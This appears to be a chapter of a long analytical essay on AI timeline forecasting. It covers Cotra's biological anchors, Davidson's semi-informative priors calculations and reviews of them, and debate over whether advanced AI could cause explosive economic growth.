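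The assumption about algorithms matters just as much, and it had much less support. Nostalgebraist mentioned this briefly, quoting Cotra's admission that she had spent less time on it than on any of the model's other three main components. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of programs that classify images. They found that by 2019 the best program needed 44 times less computation than the leading program of 2012 to reach the same accuracy, a halving about every 16 months. Christiano, summarizing an older study of six fields, suggested a halving time of 13 to 36 months. Cotra assumed a longer one, two to three years, because researchers can aim directly at a standard test such as image classification but not at a transformative model that does not yet exist.

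She warned that there was "massive room for judgment" in this step and expected many readers to want a different number. If she had kept the 16 months, the medium-horizon date would have moved from about 2046 to the late 2030s, provided spending had nearly reached its ceiling by then. Algorithms improved much faster than she had assumed.

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom Alexander quotes, found a related fault in Cotra's model. It used a wide distribution for the computation required but single fixed values for the rates at which hardware prices fall and algorithms improve, so its forecast understated the uncertainty. If each rate had also been given a distribution, a formal test could have shown that these two rates were among the inputs most in need of research.

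Alexander thought the choice of anchors mattered little by comparison, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result. That is true of the median, since the medium-horizon anchor sits in the middle and has the largest weight, but not of the range. The short-horizon and long-horizon anchors differ by a factor of ten million, which shifts the model's dates by more than two decades, so someone convinced of either would have had good reason to reject 2050. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* goes further and argues that the computation needed for AGI was the hard part all along, so Yudkowsky's objection to the method still stands.

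Readers could act on criticism of the inputs more easily than on criticism of the method. Along with the draft, Cotra published a spreadsheet in which anyone could change the weights, the rates of progress and the spending ceiling. She also published her best-guess, conservative and aggressive settings. A reader who thought algorithms would improve faster could enter a different number and see the new date, but the spreadsheet had no setting for Yudkowsky's view that the brain is the wrong place to start.

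## A statistical starting point: how long ambitious research goals take

Cotra had to judge how brains, algorithms and budgets would bear on a technology that did not yet exist, and her critics disputed many of those judgements. Her colleague Tom Davidson wanted to know how much a forecaster could say without such judgements. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI. Once a year this person learned how many researchers were working on AI, how much computation they were using, and whether anyone had built AGI yet. Davidson asked what this person should believe in 2021 about when AGI would arrive.

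The answer is a prior, a probability assigned before considering more specific evidence. Davidson's central estimates were about 8% by the end of 2036 and about 20% by 2100. The 2036 estimate is easy to compare with Karnofsky's 2016 claim that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Davidson expected readers to revise his figures once they considered what AI systems could already do.

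### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the past N days. A perfect record can't justify certainty, or two sunrises would be enough to prove a third. Laplace assumed that the chance of a sunrise is unknown but the same every day, and that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any days are observed. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the same as adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the fraction of days on which the sun rose.

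To apply the rule to AGI, treat each year of research as a trial. There were 64 failures from the beginning of 1957 to the end of 2020. With the two imaginary trials added, the record shows one success in 66, so the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/66. If 2021 fails, the chance in 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The chance that all 16 years up to the end of 2036 fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 16/81, or about 20%. The full report multiplies in one year too many. Davidson's own summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, has the right product, and both round to 20%.

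Davidson rejected this answer because the same rule, applied in 1956 before any trials had taken place, gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly. A forecaster who starts out so optimistic will still be too optimistic after 64 failures, because only those failures lower the estimate.

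The result also depends on the length of a trial, which is an arbitrary choice. Laplace's rule always gives the first trial even odds, however long it is, so the chance of success in the first decade falls to 83% if a trial lasts two years instead of one, and rises to 99% if it lasts a month.

Under the rule, people would expect something that has lasted a certain time to last about as long again. Davidson gave the example of a building that has been standing for a month. People wouldn't expect it to come down in another month, because they know roughly how long buildings last. He wanted to include similar knowledge about research projects in the calculation.

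### Four inputs

Davidson kept the idea of repeated trials and made four of Laplace's assumptions adjustable.

The first-trial probability, p, is the chance that the first trial succeeds. It expresses how hard AGI seemed before anyone had tried to build it. The number of virtual successes, v, determines how firmly the forecaster holds that opinion. The start date and the definition of a trial together determine n, the number of failures so far. The chance of success on the next trial is then

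**v / (v/p + n)**

Laplace's rule is the case where p is 1/2 and v is 1. In Davidson's central case, v is still 1 but p is 1/300, as if the forecaster had already seen 300 imaginary trials and one had succeeded. After the 64 real failures, the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance that every year from 2021 through 2036 ends without AGI is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which cancels to 363/379. The chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2036 is therefore 16/379, or 4.2%.

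When v is 1, the same cancelling reduces the chance of at least one success in the next k trials to k divided by (1/p + n + k − 1). This formula reproduces the figures in Davidson's table, which gives the chance by 2036 as 12% for a first-trial probability of 1/50, 8.9% for 1/100, 4.2% for 1/300 and 1.5% for 1/1000. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, mistakenly gives 4% as Davidson's best guess for the first trial, when it is his result for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would have given about 15% by 2036.

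In the formula, the record of failure also matters little to someone who expected AGI to be hard. The chance of success in 16 years would be 16/315, or 5.1%, without the 64 failures, and is 4.2% with them. Under Laplace's rule, the same failures reduce the chance from 94% to 20%. Davidson concluded that decades of failure are a good reason to doubt that AGI is very near, but cannot by themselves justify a probability much below 5% for 2036. Anyone who gave a lower probability within his framework must have thought from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

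The number of virtual successes matters less. Suppose someone starts with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and then sees 50 failures. The estimate falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, to 1/600 with a tenth of one, and only to 1/105 with ten. Davidson thought the drop to 1/600 was an overreaction, since 50 failures would not be very surprising. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1. In the central case, choosing 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the 2036 figure from 4.2% to 3.6%.

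The start date also has a limited effect, provided that the forecaster gives less weight to the distant past, when technology advanced very slowly. People have arguably been trying to automate work since 5000 BC, and counting every year since then as a full trial would cut the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%. Davidson instead weighted each year by population, economic growth or technical progress, and found that the whole period before 1956 was worth only 139 to 220 modern years. The central estimate is then about 3%. Starting in 2000, roughly when computers as powerful as a brain first became affordable, raises it to 4.8%.

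### Comparable achievements

The result therefore depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability. Davidson estimated it from four reference classes, which are groups of past or possible achievements that resemble AGI in some respect.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious research field is trying to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
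| Technology that transforms work and society | Two cases: the agricultural and industrial revolutions | Below 1/130 | Some |
| Other major technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | About ten candidates, few of which will succeed within a decade | Below 1/100, or 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Roughly a 1 in 170 chance each year that someone settles an open one | About 1/170 | Least |

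The first class provides the reason to take AGI seriously. Before 1900 nobody had achieved sustained, controlled flight in a heavier-than-air machine, and by 1969 people had landed on the Moon. In 1927 biologists did not know that DNA carried genetic information, and 30 years later they understood how it directs the making of proteins. But Davidson acknowledged that a list of successes leaves out the failures. He tried to correct for this with a cautious estimate of 1/300, which gives a field like AI only a 25% chance of reaching its goal within a century.

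The second class favors a lower estimate. Davidson assumed that a transformation is more likely in years when technology advances faster, so that a 2% improvement carries twice the chance of a 1% improvement. On that assumption, the annual chance of a transformative technology in the late 1950s was between 1/130 and 1/40, much higher than a simple average of two transformations in about 10,000 years would suggest. The chance of AGI should be no higher than that, because AGI is only one way such a transformation could happen.

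The third class checks for consistency. If AGI gets a certain probability because it is the goal of a research field, other technologies that researchers are pursuing should get similar probabilities, and the total should not imply an implausible number of world-changing inventions every decade. The data on mathematical conjectures, collected by the research group AI Impacts, are the best of the four, but Davidson doubted that settling a conjecture is much like building AGI.

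He combined the classes by judgement into a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best single number. He called all the arguments fairly weak and thought reasonable estimates could differ from his by a factor of three or more in either direction. A factor of three moves the 2036 estimate to about 1.6% or 8.9%. The class he found most relevant rests on a short, hand-picked list, and the best data came from the class he considered least relevant. He suggested testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, to see whether it gives sensible probabilities in general, but left this for future work.

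### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort because the field of AI had far more researchers and computing power in 2020 than in 1960, and both were growing quickly. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation with two other kinds of trial.

In the first, a trial is a fixed percentage increase in all the research ever done on AI, measured in researcher-years. A percentage makes sense if progress gets harder as a field matures, so that going from 100 to 200 researcher-years achieves about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. Davidson took this as the normal rate and counted one year of research at that rate as one trial. He estimated from the number of published papers that AI research was growing by about 11% a year.

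At 11% growth, research accumulates about two and a half times as fast as at 4.3%. The 64 years up to 2020 then count as about 160 failed trials, and the next 16 years as about 40 more trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of success in those 16 years is 40/(300 + 160 + 39), or 8%, matching the 7.9% in Davidson's table. The estimate roughly doubles, rather than rising two and a half times, because faster growth also means that more trials have already failed.

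In the second version, a trial is a percentage increase in the computation used for the largest training run so far. This requires an exchange rate between research and computation. Davidson derived one from an image classification study that Cotra had also used, which found a 44-fold saving in computation over seven years. He estimated that the total amount of AI research had roughly doubled in that time, so one doubling of research was equivalent to about five doublings of computation.

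He started the count with the computation that one dollar could buy in 1956. By the time OpenAI trained GPT-3, the price of computation had fallen by a factor of about 100 billion and spending on the largest run had risen to $4.6 million. At his exchange rate, that comes to about 190 failed trials. He expected the price to fall by another factor of 100 by 2036. If spending rose only to $100 million, there would be about 37 more trials, and his table gives AGI a 7% chance. If spending rose to $100 billion, there would be nearly twice as many, and the chance is 13%.

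Davidson then set the first-trial probability from biological quantities, for example by assuming even odds of AGI once a training run matched the computation done by a brain in 30 years or by all of evolution. These versions gave between 12% and 22%, partly because some of them start the count much later and so include few failures. He averaged them with the earlier result to get a central estimate of 15% for the computation method. He admitted that this departed somewhat from the spirit of the exercise. His report is also not fully independent of Cotra's, since he took the price projections, the highest spending figure and the estimate for evolution from her draft. If her projections were wrong, this part of his forecast would be wrong in the same direction.

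### The combined estimate

To get his overall figures, Davidson gave each version of the calculation an initial weight, then adjusted the weights because AGI had not been developed by 2020. This shifted weight from versions that had made AGI likely by then to versions that had made it unlikely. He also reserved some probability for AGI being impossible.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
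| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Weight on a late start date | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Annual growth in AI research | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Spending on the largest training run by 2036 | not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
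| **AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

Davidson set the weights by intuition and published an online tool that let readers enter their own. The low and high columns are fairly extreme because each combines several cautious or several bold assumptions.

Adjusting for past failure can make a more optimistic starting assumption produce a lower probability of AGI. Suppose someone counts each calendar year as a trial and starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. A first-trial probability of 1/50 gives a 7.9% chance of AGI by 2036, while 1/10 gives only 5.9%. If AGI were as easy as 1/10 implies, 64 years without it would be very surprising. The best explanation would be that AGI is impossible, and the probability of that rises from 20% to 67%. Davidson took this as a strong reason to reject first-trial probabilities above 1/20.

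The estimate for 2036 also includes the chance of AGI in the years just after 2020, which someone who knew the state of AI research might have ruled out. If AGI does not arrive by the end of 2025, the central estimate for 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%. That adjustment accounts only for the absence of AGI, not for any progress researchers have made towards it.

### Whether a "first trial" means anything

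On the forum LessWrong, a reader of Epoch AI's guide *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the whole model worthless. The reader saw no clear-cut first trial and thought that even if there had been one, its chance of success would be a poor guide to later attempts. Every invention has prerequisites, the reader argued, so early attempts have essentially no chance, and success becomes nearly inevitable once the prerequisites are in place.

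Another reader replied with the example of Thomas Edison, who tested thousands of plant materials as filaments for a light bulb. Each test had about the same chance of success, and Edison would have finished sooner if he had tried carbonized cotton earlier. The first reader answered that Edison joined the effort late. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb even in hundreds of years of trying, and by Edison's time others had been working on incandescent lighting for most of a century. A constant chance of success might describe Edison's own tests but not the whole history of attempts.

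The complaint about the first trial is easier to answer, because the first-trial probability does not have to describe a real event. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means that, before research began, AGI had even odds of arriving within 299 years. A forecaster can assess that claim without deciding what happened in 1957. The length of a trial also makes almost no difference, as long as the forecaster adjusts the probability to match. With monthly trials and a first-trial probability of 1/3600, there have been 768 failures and 192 trials remain, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 192/4559, again 4.2%.

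Davidson agreed that a constant chance of success was unrealistic and tested models without it. In one, AGI requires several independent achievements, so the chance of finishing all of them is very low at first and rises later. He adjusted the inputs to keep the chance of AGI in the first 100 years the same. The central calendar-year estimate for 2036 then rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred, because these models move probability from the early decades to later ones. He also simulated steps that researchers must complete in order. After about 50 years, the yearly chance of success was within a factor of two of the simple model's.

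The models agree because none of them contains any information about how many steps remain. In 2020 the next success might complete AGI or be the first of many, and averaging over these possibilities gives a moderate chance each year. The light-bulb objection therefore affects the calculation less than the reader supposed, but it does show that Davidson left out what people know about which prerequisites are already in place. A chemist in 1870 knew a lot about this for electric lighting, and AI researchers in 2021 knew something comparable about their own field, though they disagreed about what it implied. Davidson excluded such knowledge on purpose, so his estimate is only a starting point for someone who has it.

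The agreement also depends on what Davidson held constant. If the forecaster instead fixes the chance of AGI over the first 500 years at a low value, a model with many steps can give a lower figure for 2036 than the simple model. Davidson thought it reasonable to give that view some weight but not to be confident in it.

### What the reviewers said

Open Philanthropy published three reviews of the report with Davidson's responses. Garfinkel was among those who had commented on earlier drafts, and the programme partly addressed his complaint about unwritten arguments.

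The economist Robin Hanson was unhappy with the presentation in his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, dated 9 December 2020. He wrote that the opening pages of an ideal mathematical paper make the assumptions and conclusions clear, so a reader who trusts the author can skip the rest, but that in less ideal papers the reader has to dig for key assumptions scattered throughout.

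His more serious objection was that the framework leaves out too many important details for this purpose. Suppose the true distribution of arrival dates is a lump somewhere in the future, while the model's distribution falls steadily from the day research began. The two may have similar medians and still differ greatly at the early end. Hanson was therefore more comfortable using such a model to estimate a median than to estimate the date by which there is a small chance of success. But the report's main result, 8% by 2036, is an estimate of the second kind. Davidson's models with several steps partly meet this objection by removing the unrealistic peak at the beginning, but they do not produce a lump at any particular date. Davidson considered it a strength of his framework that it spreads probability fairly evenly, and so could not express a belief that AGI will probably arrive between,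 say, 2050 and 2070.

The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser objected to the precision of the answer. The version they reviewed gave a final figure of 7.3%, and they thought the decimal place hid the vagueness of the question and the arbitrary choices behind the inputs. They recommended a wider range. They also raised the possibility that evidence this poor does not justify any exact probability, whereas Davidson presented his range as several exact probabilities that would be reasonable. In the published report he rounded the main result to 8% and wrote that precision beyond one significant figure was not meaningful, but he still combined everything into a single central number.

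Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who studies reasoning under uncertainty, called the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI would arrive. If the aim was a single number, he thought Davidson's was probably as reasonable as any other, although he would not bet money on it. He guessed that ten clever people thinking together would come up with relevant factors the report had missed, such as a government turning against AI research or one country attacking another that seemed close to a breakthrough. He also thought the report should have paid more attention to how the chances change after each breakthrough. He took the data on mathematical conjectures more seriously than Davidson did, as evidence about how often breakthroughs of any kind occur.

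Halpern mainly objected to the aim of settling on a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin about which nothing is known both get a probability of one half, yet a sensible person might act differently in the two cases. He wanted Davidson to keep a set of weighted probability distributions and ask what someone should do in light of all of them. His preferred rule was to choose the action that minimizes the worst weighted regret, where regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best one available.

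Davidson replied that he had wanted to begin with the simplest version of the analysis, and that comparing decision rules would require a model of the available actions and their value. He gave an example in which investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Only one of five equally weighted views holds that AGI is near. Investing has an average value of 3/5, so someone who maximizes expected value does not invest. But the maximum regret is 1 for investing and 2 for not investing, so someone who follows Halpern's rule invests.

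Both people in the example have the same forecast but disagree about whether to spend the money. For a grantmaker, their disagreement matters at least as much as whether the right figure for 2036 is 5% or 10%. Davidson agreed that the question deserved further work.

A critic later argued that anyone who accepted these reviews would not use the report to guide decisions as Karnofsky did. Davidson disagreed, pointing out that Halpern, Hájek and Strasser had criticized the precision of the estimate and the use of a single probability, but had not argued that it was too high or too low. That is a fair description of their reviews, but it gives the estimate little support. None of the three offered a better estimate, and they doubted that the evidence could determine one.

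### Compared with Cotra's forecast

Epoch AI read approximate probabilities for several dates off Davidson's results, as it had for Cotra's.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Cotra | 8% | 47% | 78% |

Epoch AI labelled both sets of figures as forecasts of transformative AI, although Davidson's are for AGI. Transformative AI could come before AGI, which would explain some of the gap between the forecasts, but hardly all 36 percentage points in 2050.

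Most of the difference between the two forecasts comes from what each method can represent. In Cotra's model, the probability rises steeply once developers can afford the computation that an anchor requires. Davidson's framework has no such threshold. It spreads the probability fairly evenly over future trials, and the yearly number of trials drops after 2036, when he assumed that growth in AI research would return to the normal rate and that spending on computation would stop rising. His median date is after 2100.

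The two forecasts are compatible, because Davidson's leaves out the evidence that Cotra's depends on. Someone who began with his 11% for 2050 would have good reason to move a long way towards her 47% if they found her argument about computation convincing. They would need some other reason to move if they agreed with Yudkowsky that brains provide almost no evidence about the date.

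## Economic history and growth theory: could AI make the economy grow ten times faster?

Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires annual growth of 20–30%, up to ten times the world average since 1900. If the economy cannot grow that fast, no AI will ever meet her definition, however cheap computation becomes, and her 47% probability of transformative AI by 2050 is wrong for reasons unrelated to the brain comparisons behind it. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked whether economics gives good grounds for dismissing her forecast in this way. He defined "explosive growth" as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the total value of what the world produces, and asked how likely it was by 2100.

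At 30% a year, output doubles in about 2.6 years. Britain and the United States took about 70 years to move their factories and homes to electricity. In a plain-language summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson calculated that this would take seven years if everything happened ten times as fast. He added that such fast growth would not necessarily be good for people. AI would not necessarily be safe even if such growth proved impossible, since a system could threaten people without making them richer.

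Economists who forecast growth to 2100 did not expect it to be explosive. In the most thorough survey Davidson found, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until then. But the survey showed participants growth rates for the 20th century only, did not mention AI, and gave them no chance to comment on outcomes they thought less than 10% likely. They rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. Some statistical models put explosive growth more than 25 standard deviations from the mean, but those models assume that growth always returns to a fixed long-run rate, which rules out a lasting acceleration whatever the data show.

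### Twelve thousand years of acceleration

The forecasters had good reason to expect steady growth. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, with no sign of speeding up. Over a longer period, however, world growth has sped up. By the estimates that David Roodman used, world output first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3% around 1400 and faster than 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took more than 6,000 years, and the second took only about 500.

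Roodman's 2020 model has a single variable, gross world product, and a term for random shocks. Without the shocks, it comes to this:

**growth rate = a × (world output)^b**

Growth is steady if b is zero, but if b is positive, a bigger economy grows faster, and each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before. If the first doubling takes 100 years and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before, the second takes 70 years, the third 49, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 333 years. Roodman fitted the model to estimates of output going back to 10,000 BCE, and his curve reaches infinity by 2047. The model's median date for the first year of 30% growth is 2043, with an 80% chance that the year falls between 2034 and 2065.

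Output can't be infinite, but Davidson replied that many good theories hold only under certain conditions, as Newton's mechanics does at speeds far below that of light. He added that growth might reach 30% a year long before the economy ran into physical limits.

The quality of the ancient data has a fairly small effect on the predicted date of explosive growth. When Roodman pushed all his estimates to the top or bottom of their plausible ranges, the date moved by less than five years. The recent data are a bigger problem, because models of this kind imply that the world economy should already have been growing by about 7% a year, twice the actual rate over the previous two decades. Davidson built a version that starts from actual growth and keeps the historical pattern of acceleration. It delays explosive growth by about 40 years, and he gave it more weight than Roodman's model.

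Two of the economists who reviewed Davidson's report distrusted any such extrapolation. One had a daughter who tripled in weight in her first year. At that rate she would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18, but she weighed a little over 100. The other, Korinek, made the same point about animal size in *Comments on GWP Growth*. Animals stayed microscopic for billions of years, then grew ever faster until the dinosaurs. If that trend had continued, some creatures would now be tall enough to grasp the Moon.

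Garfinkel doubted that growth had accelerated smoothly. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, he wrote that the history looked so complex and varied that he would be very surprised if a model with one variable, a noise term and a few fixed parameters could describe it. He thought growth might have been slow and roughly constant until about 1500, then risen once, over several centuries, to its modern rate. Roodman defended the "outside view", which means forecasting from the broad record instead of the details of the case. Davidson accepted that the data before 1500 were too poor to settle the matter. But he argued that a single jump would not rule out another, and that people in 1600 could not have imagined the industry that made the earlier jump possible.

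### The loop between people and ideas

An extrapolation is more convincing if something explains the trend. Several economists had proposed the same explanation, which Davidson called the ideas feedback loop. A small, poor population slowly discovers better ways to farm. The extra food supports more people, who have more ideas, so the next improvement comes sooner. If it takes 100 new ideas to double the population, the first doubling might take 3,000 years, the second 1,000 and the third 300.

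Some evidence for this comes from five regions that rising seas separated about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. The economist Michael Kremer found that the regions ranked in the same order by technology in 1500 as by population when they were separated. The chance of a perfect match by luck is 1 in 120. However, Eurasia also had better plants and animals to domesticate, which might explain its lead regardless of its population.

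Around 1880 people in rich countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. More output no longer led to more people, and growth in these countries stopped accelerating soon afterwards, as the theory implies. Davidson argues that machines able to do people's work would restore the feedback. More output would pay for more AI workers, which would produce more ideas and so raise output again.

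The mathematics is simple. Economists often write output as

**output = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7**

where K is capital, such as machines and buildings, L is labour and A is the level of technology. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, because one could build a second copy of every factory and staff it. The second factory can use the same designs as the first, so nobody needs to double the ideas. If technology improves as well, output more than doubles.

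How much productivity improves depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu's review *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023, revised 2024) uses an estimate from American data that doubling research effort multiplies productivity by 2^0.32, or about 1.25, in the long run. Growth speeds up if the exponents on all the inputs that output can buy more of add up to more than 1. The table applies these modern figures to all three periods as an illustration.

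| Period | What more output produces | Sum of exponents | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before about 1880 | Capital, people and ideas | 0.3 + 0.7 + 0.32 = 1.32, minus something for the fixed supply of land | Speeds up |
| Since about 1880 | Capital and ideas | 0.3 + 0.32 = 0.62 | Steady or slowing |
| If AI can do all work | Capital, AI workers and ideas | 0.3 + 0.7 + 0.32 = 1.32 | Speeds up |

In the middle period, growth depends mainly on the rising number of researchers, which comes from outside the loop. The United Nations expects population growth to slow this century, so Davidson thought economic growth would probably slow too without advanced AI.

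In the third case AI workers are a kind of capital, and the equation reduces to output = A × K. If people reinvest a share s of output each year, and a share d of capital wears out, capital grows at a rate of s × A − d. Better technology then raises the growth rate permanently. With a quarter of output reinvested and 5% of capital wearing out, growth reaches 30% when a dollar of capital produces $1.40 a year. In the early 2020s a dollar of capital in the United States produced roughly 40 cents a year.

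This answers a common objection that diminishing returns to research would stop an explosion. Diminishing returns slow the improvement of A, but the growth rate keeps rising as long as A does. Korinek persuaded Davidson to state the condition generally, as increasing returns to whatever inputs people can accumulate, rather than tying it to labour.

The argument also makes Roodman's date of 2043 much less informative. His model assumes that more output still leads to more workers, which has not been true in rich countries for about 140 years and will become true again only if AI can replace people. Davidson concluded that nobody should trust models of this kind until such AI exists. Korinek agreed that they cannot predict when such AI will arrive, so Roodman's date is not independent support for Cotra's forecast.

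### Davidson's odds

Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He multiplied a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a more than one-in-three chance that it then causes explosive growth. For the first figure, he could choose from estimates for 2080 ranging from about 15% in his own earlier report to about 70% in Cotra's. He based the second on his judgement of how far the objections weaken the models.

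Both factors are lower limits, so the product is one too. In the outline of his appendices, Davidson put the probability at about 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu quote this figure as if it assumed that advanced AI had already arrived, which makes him sound more sceptical than he was. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* overstated his confidence by calling 30% annual growth his "startling prediction". Davidson also gave at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the economy would be doubling only every 50 years or so, a growth rate of about 1.4%.

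### Benjamin Jones's objections

Open Philanthropy asked Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, to review the report. He had written one of the main papers on AI and growth with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones. He praised the report's clarity and balance but thought 30% growth very unlikely, though he didn't give a probability.

Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise has some precedent. Jones replied that the ratio depends almost entirely on the starting point. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and by the same reasoning 300% would have a precedent. If it was once zero, the ratio is infinite. History reliably shows that growth can rise by about three percentage points, but nobody has ever seen it rise by 30.

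Davidson conceded some of this and relied less on the ratio afterwards. He asked Jones to imagine two economists in 1600. One says that growth has already risen tenfold and might do so again. The other answers, as Jones had, that growth has only ever risen by a fraction of a percentage point and that an economy doubling every 25 years is absurd. The second economist would have been wrong. To keep the ratio from becoming arbitrarily large, Davidson suggested counting only growth rates that had lasted for several doublings of output. I think Jones is right on the narrow point, because a ratio that can be 10 or 100 depending on the choice of century gives no reason to expect 30% growth in particular. But Davidson needed only to show that such growth isn't absurd.

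To show how extreme 30% growth would be, Jones also wrote that 25 years of it would make people 1,000 times richer (the exact figure is about 700). Average income in the United States was about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starving, so those 25 years would have to bring several times as much progress in living standards as all of human history. Davidson answered that for most of history progress went into feeding more people, not into making each one richer. He preferred to say that ten years at 30% would bring roughly as much progress as the last 100 years. Jones granted that he might have overstated the comparison but asked how long the growth was supposed to last. A century of it would multiply income by about 250 billion, which he considered practically infinite, and he found a decade more plausible.

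Jones expected people to adopt the technology slowly even if it existed. Air travel required airports, supply chains and pilots in place of stables and coachmen. Something vastly more productive than the aeroplane would make all of that obsolete, and pilots and aeroplane owners would try to prevent this. Governments already struggle to protect displaced workers when growth is 2%, and most people live in countries that don't make full use of existing technology.

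Davidson looked for ways the economy could grow rapidly without new infrastructure. If everyone lived like people who spend $1 million a year, average income would rise a hundredfold, which would take about 18 years at 30% annual growth. AI experts in medicine, law or engineering could work over existing networks, with licensed professionals approving the results, and could guide less skilled workers through practical jobs. Jones considered the point about raising everyone's living standards a separate argument. He thought poor countries lag behind mainly because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and he had seen no account of how AI would fix these problems. Davidson thought a shortage of skill also contributed, since highly trained people who move to poor countries tend to earn well there.

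Davidson agreed that politics could delay an explosion considerably but doubted that it could prevent one for good, because a single region that allowed full automation would come to dominate world output. By my arithmetic, a region that starts with 1% of the world economy and grows by 30% a year, while the rest grows by 3%, overtakes everyone else combined in about 20 years. This assumes that the region can keep buying the energy and materials it needs, and that its neighbours don't stop it.

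### Bottlenecks

Jones's main argument was about bottlenecks, which he called "where the action is". In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Agriculture once made up about half of the American economy, but it became so productive that food grew cheap and farming's share fell to a couple of per cent, so further improvements in farming hardly affect total output. Computing followed the same course. The number of calculations a given sum buys has grown by more than 30% a year for decades, but economic growth has not accelerated. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, the sceptical side added electricity and modern chemistry, which each transformed daily life while American growth stayed near 2% a year.

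The economist William Baumol described the general pattern, in which people spend a shrinking share of their income on what they are good at producing and a growing share on what remains difficult, such as repairing a window or a broken leg. Jones thought AI would have to automate everything to escape this, and that even full automation might not be enough. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them does not get anyone across town sooner and may worsen traffic. To shorten the trip, somebody must invent a faster vehicle. Research also has bottlenecks, because researchers must test theories with experiments. If an AI physicist needed a bigger particle collider to choose between two theories, it would have to wait years for people or machines to build one.

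Davidson accepted the pattern and used it to explain why past automation had not accelerated growth. If machines make the bread and cheese but a person must assemble the sandwich, sandwiches are made only as fast as that person works. But he disagreed about what follows, because machines with all human abilities would leave no task that needs a person. He thought a huge effort by AI researchers might remove the last such tasks or reorganize production to do without them. Some bottlenecks might exist because people prefer a human carer or priest, but this would not limit a group without that preference. Countries competing for military power would also be unlikely to let spending on automated weapons fall to nothing.

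He thought it less than 50% likely that some physical, legal or human limit would keep growth below 30%. His evidence that such growth is possible was that people already manage companies growing by 30% a year and that bacteria multiply far faster. He also wrote that he had spent very little time on the question. This is a serious gap, because the limits he had in mind, such as building, mining, experiments and regulation, are similar to the ones Jones based his argument on.

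### The other reviewers

The economist who had compared growth to a child's weight thought that productivity might grow much faster than output. If productivity rose by 30% a year and a third of that reached wages, real pay would double about every seven years. A worker who started at 21 could then retire at 35, or work 15 hours a week. Total output might hardly rise, because people would work less. The reviewer put the probability of explosive growth in output at about 0%, even if AI could replace people in all tasks, and the probability of explosive growth in productivity at perhaps 20%.

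This reviewer, an economist, thought that demand would also slow growth. Once people have all the refrigerators they want, they spend their money on other things, such as holidays or operations. Davidson pointed out that the very rich spend thousands of times as much as other people. The reviewer replied that they spend it on things like suits made from hand-spun yarn, which are valuable partly because they take so much labour to produce. But the reviewer agreed that demand for better health might never run out, and that people might keep building AI researchers to meet it.

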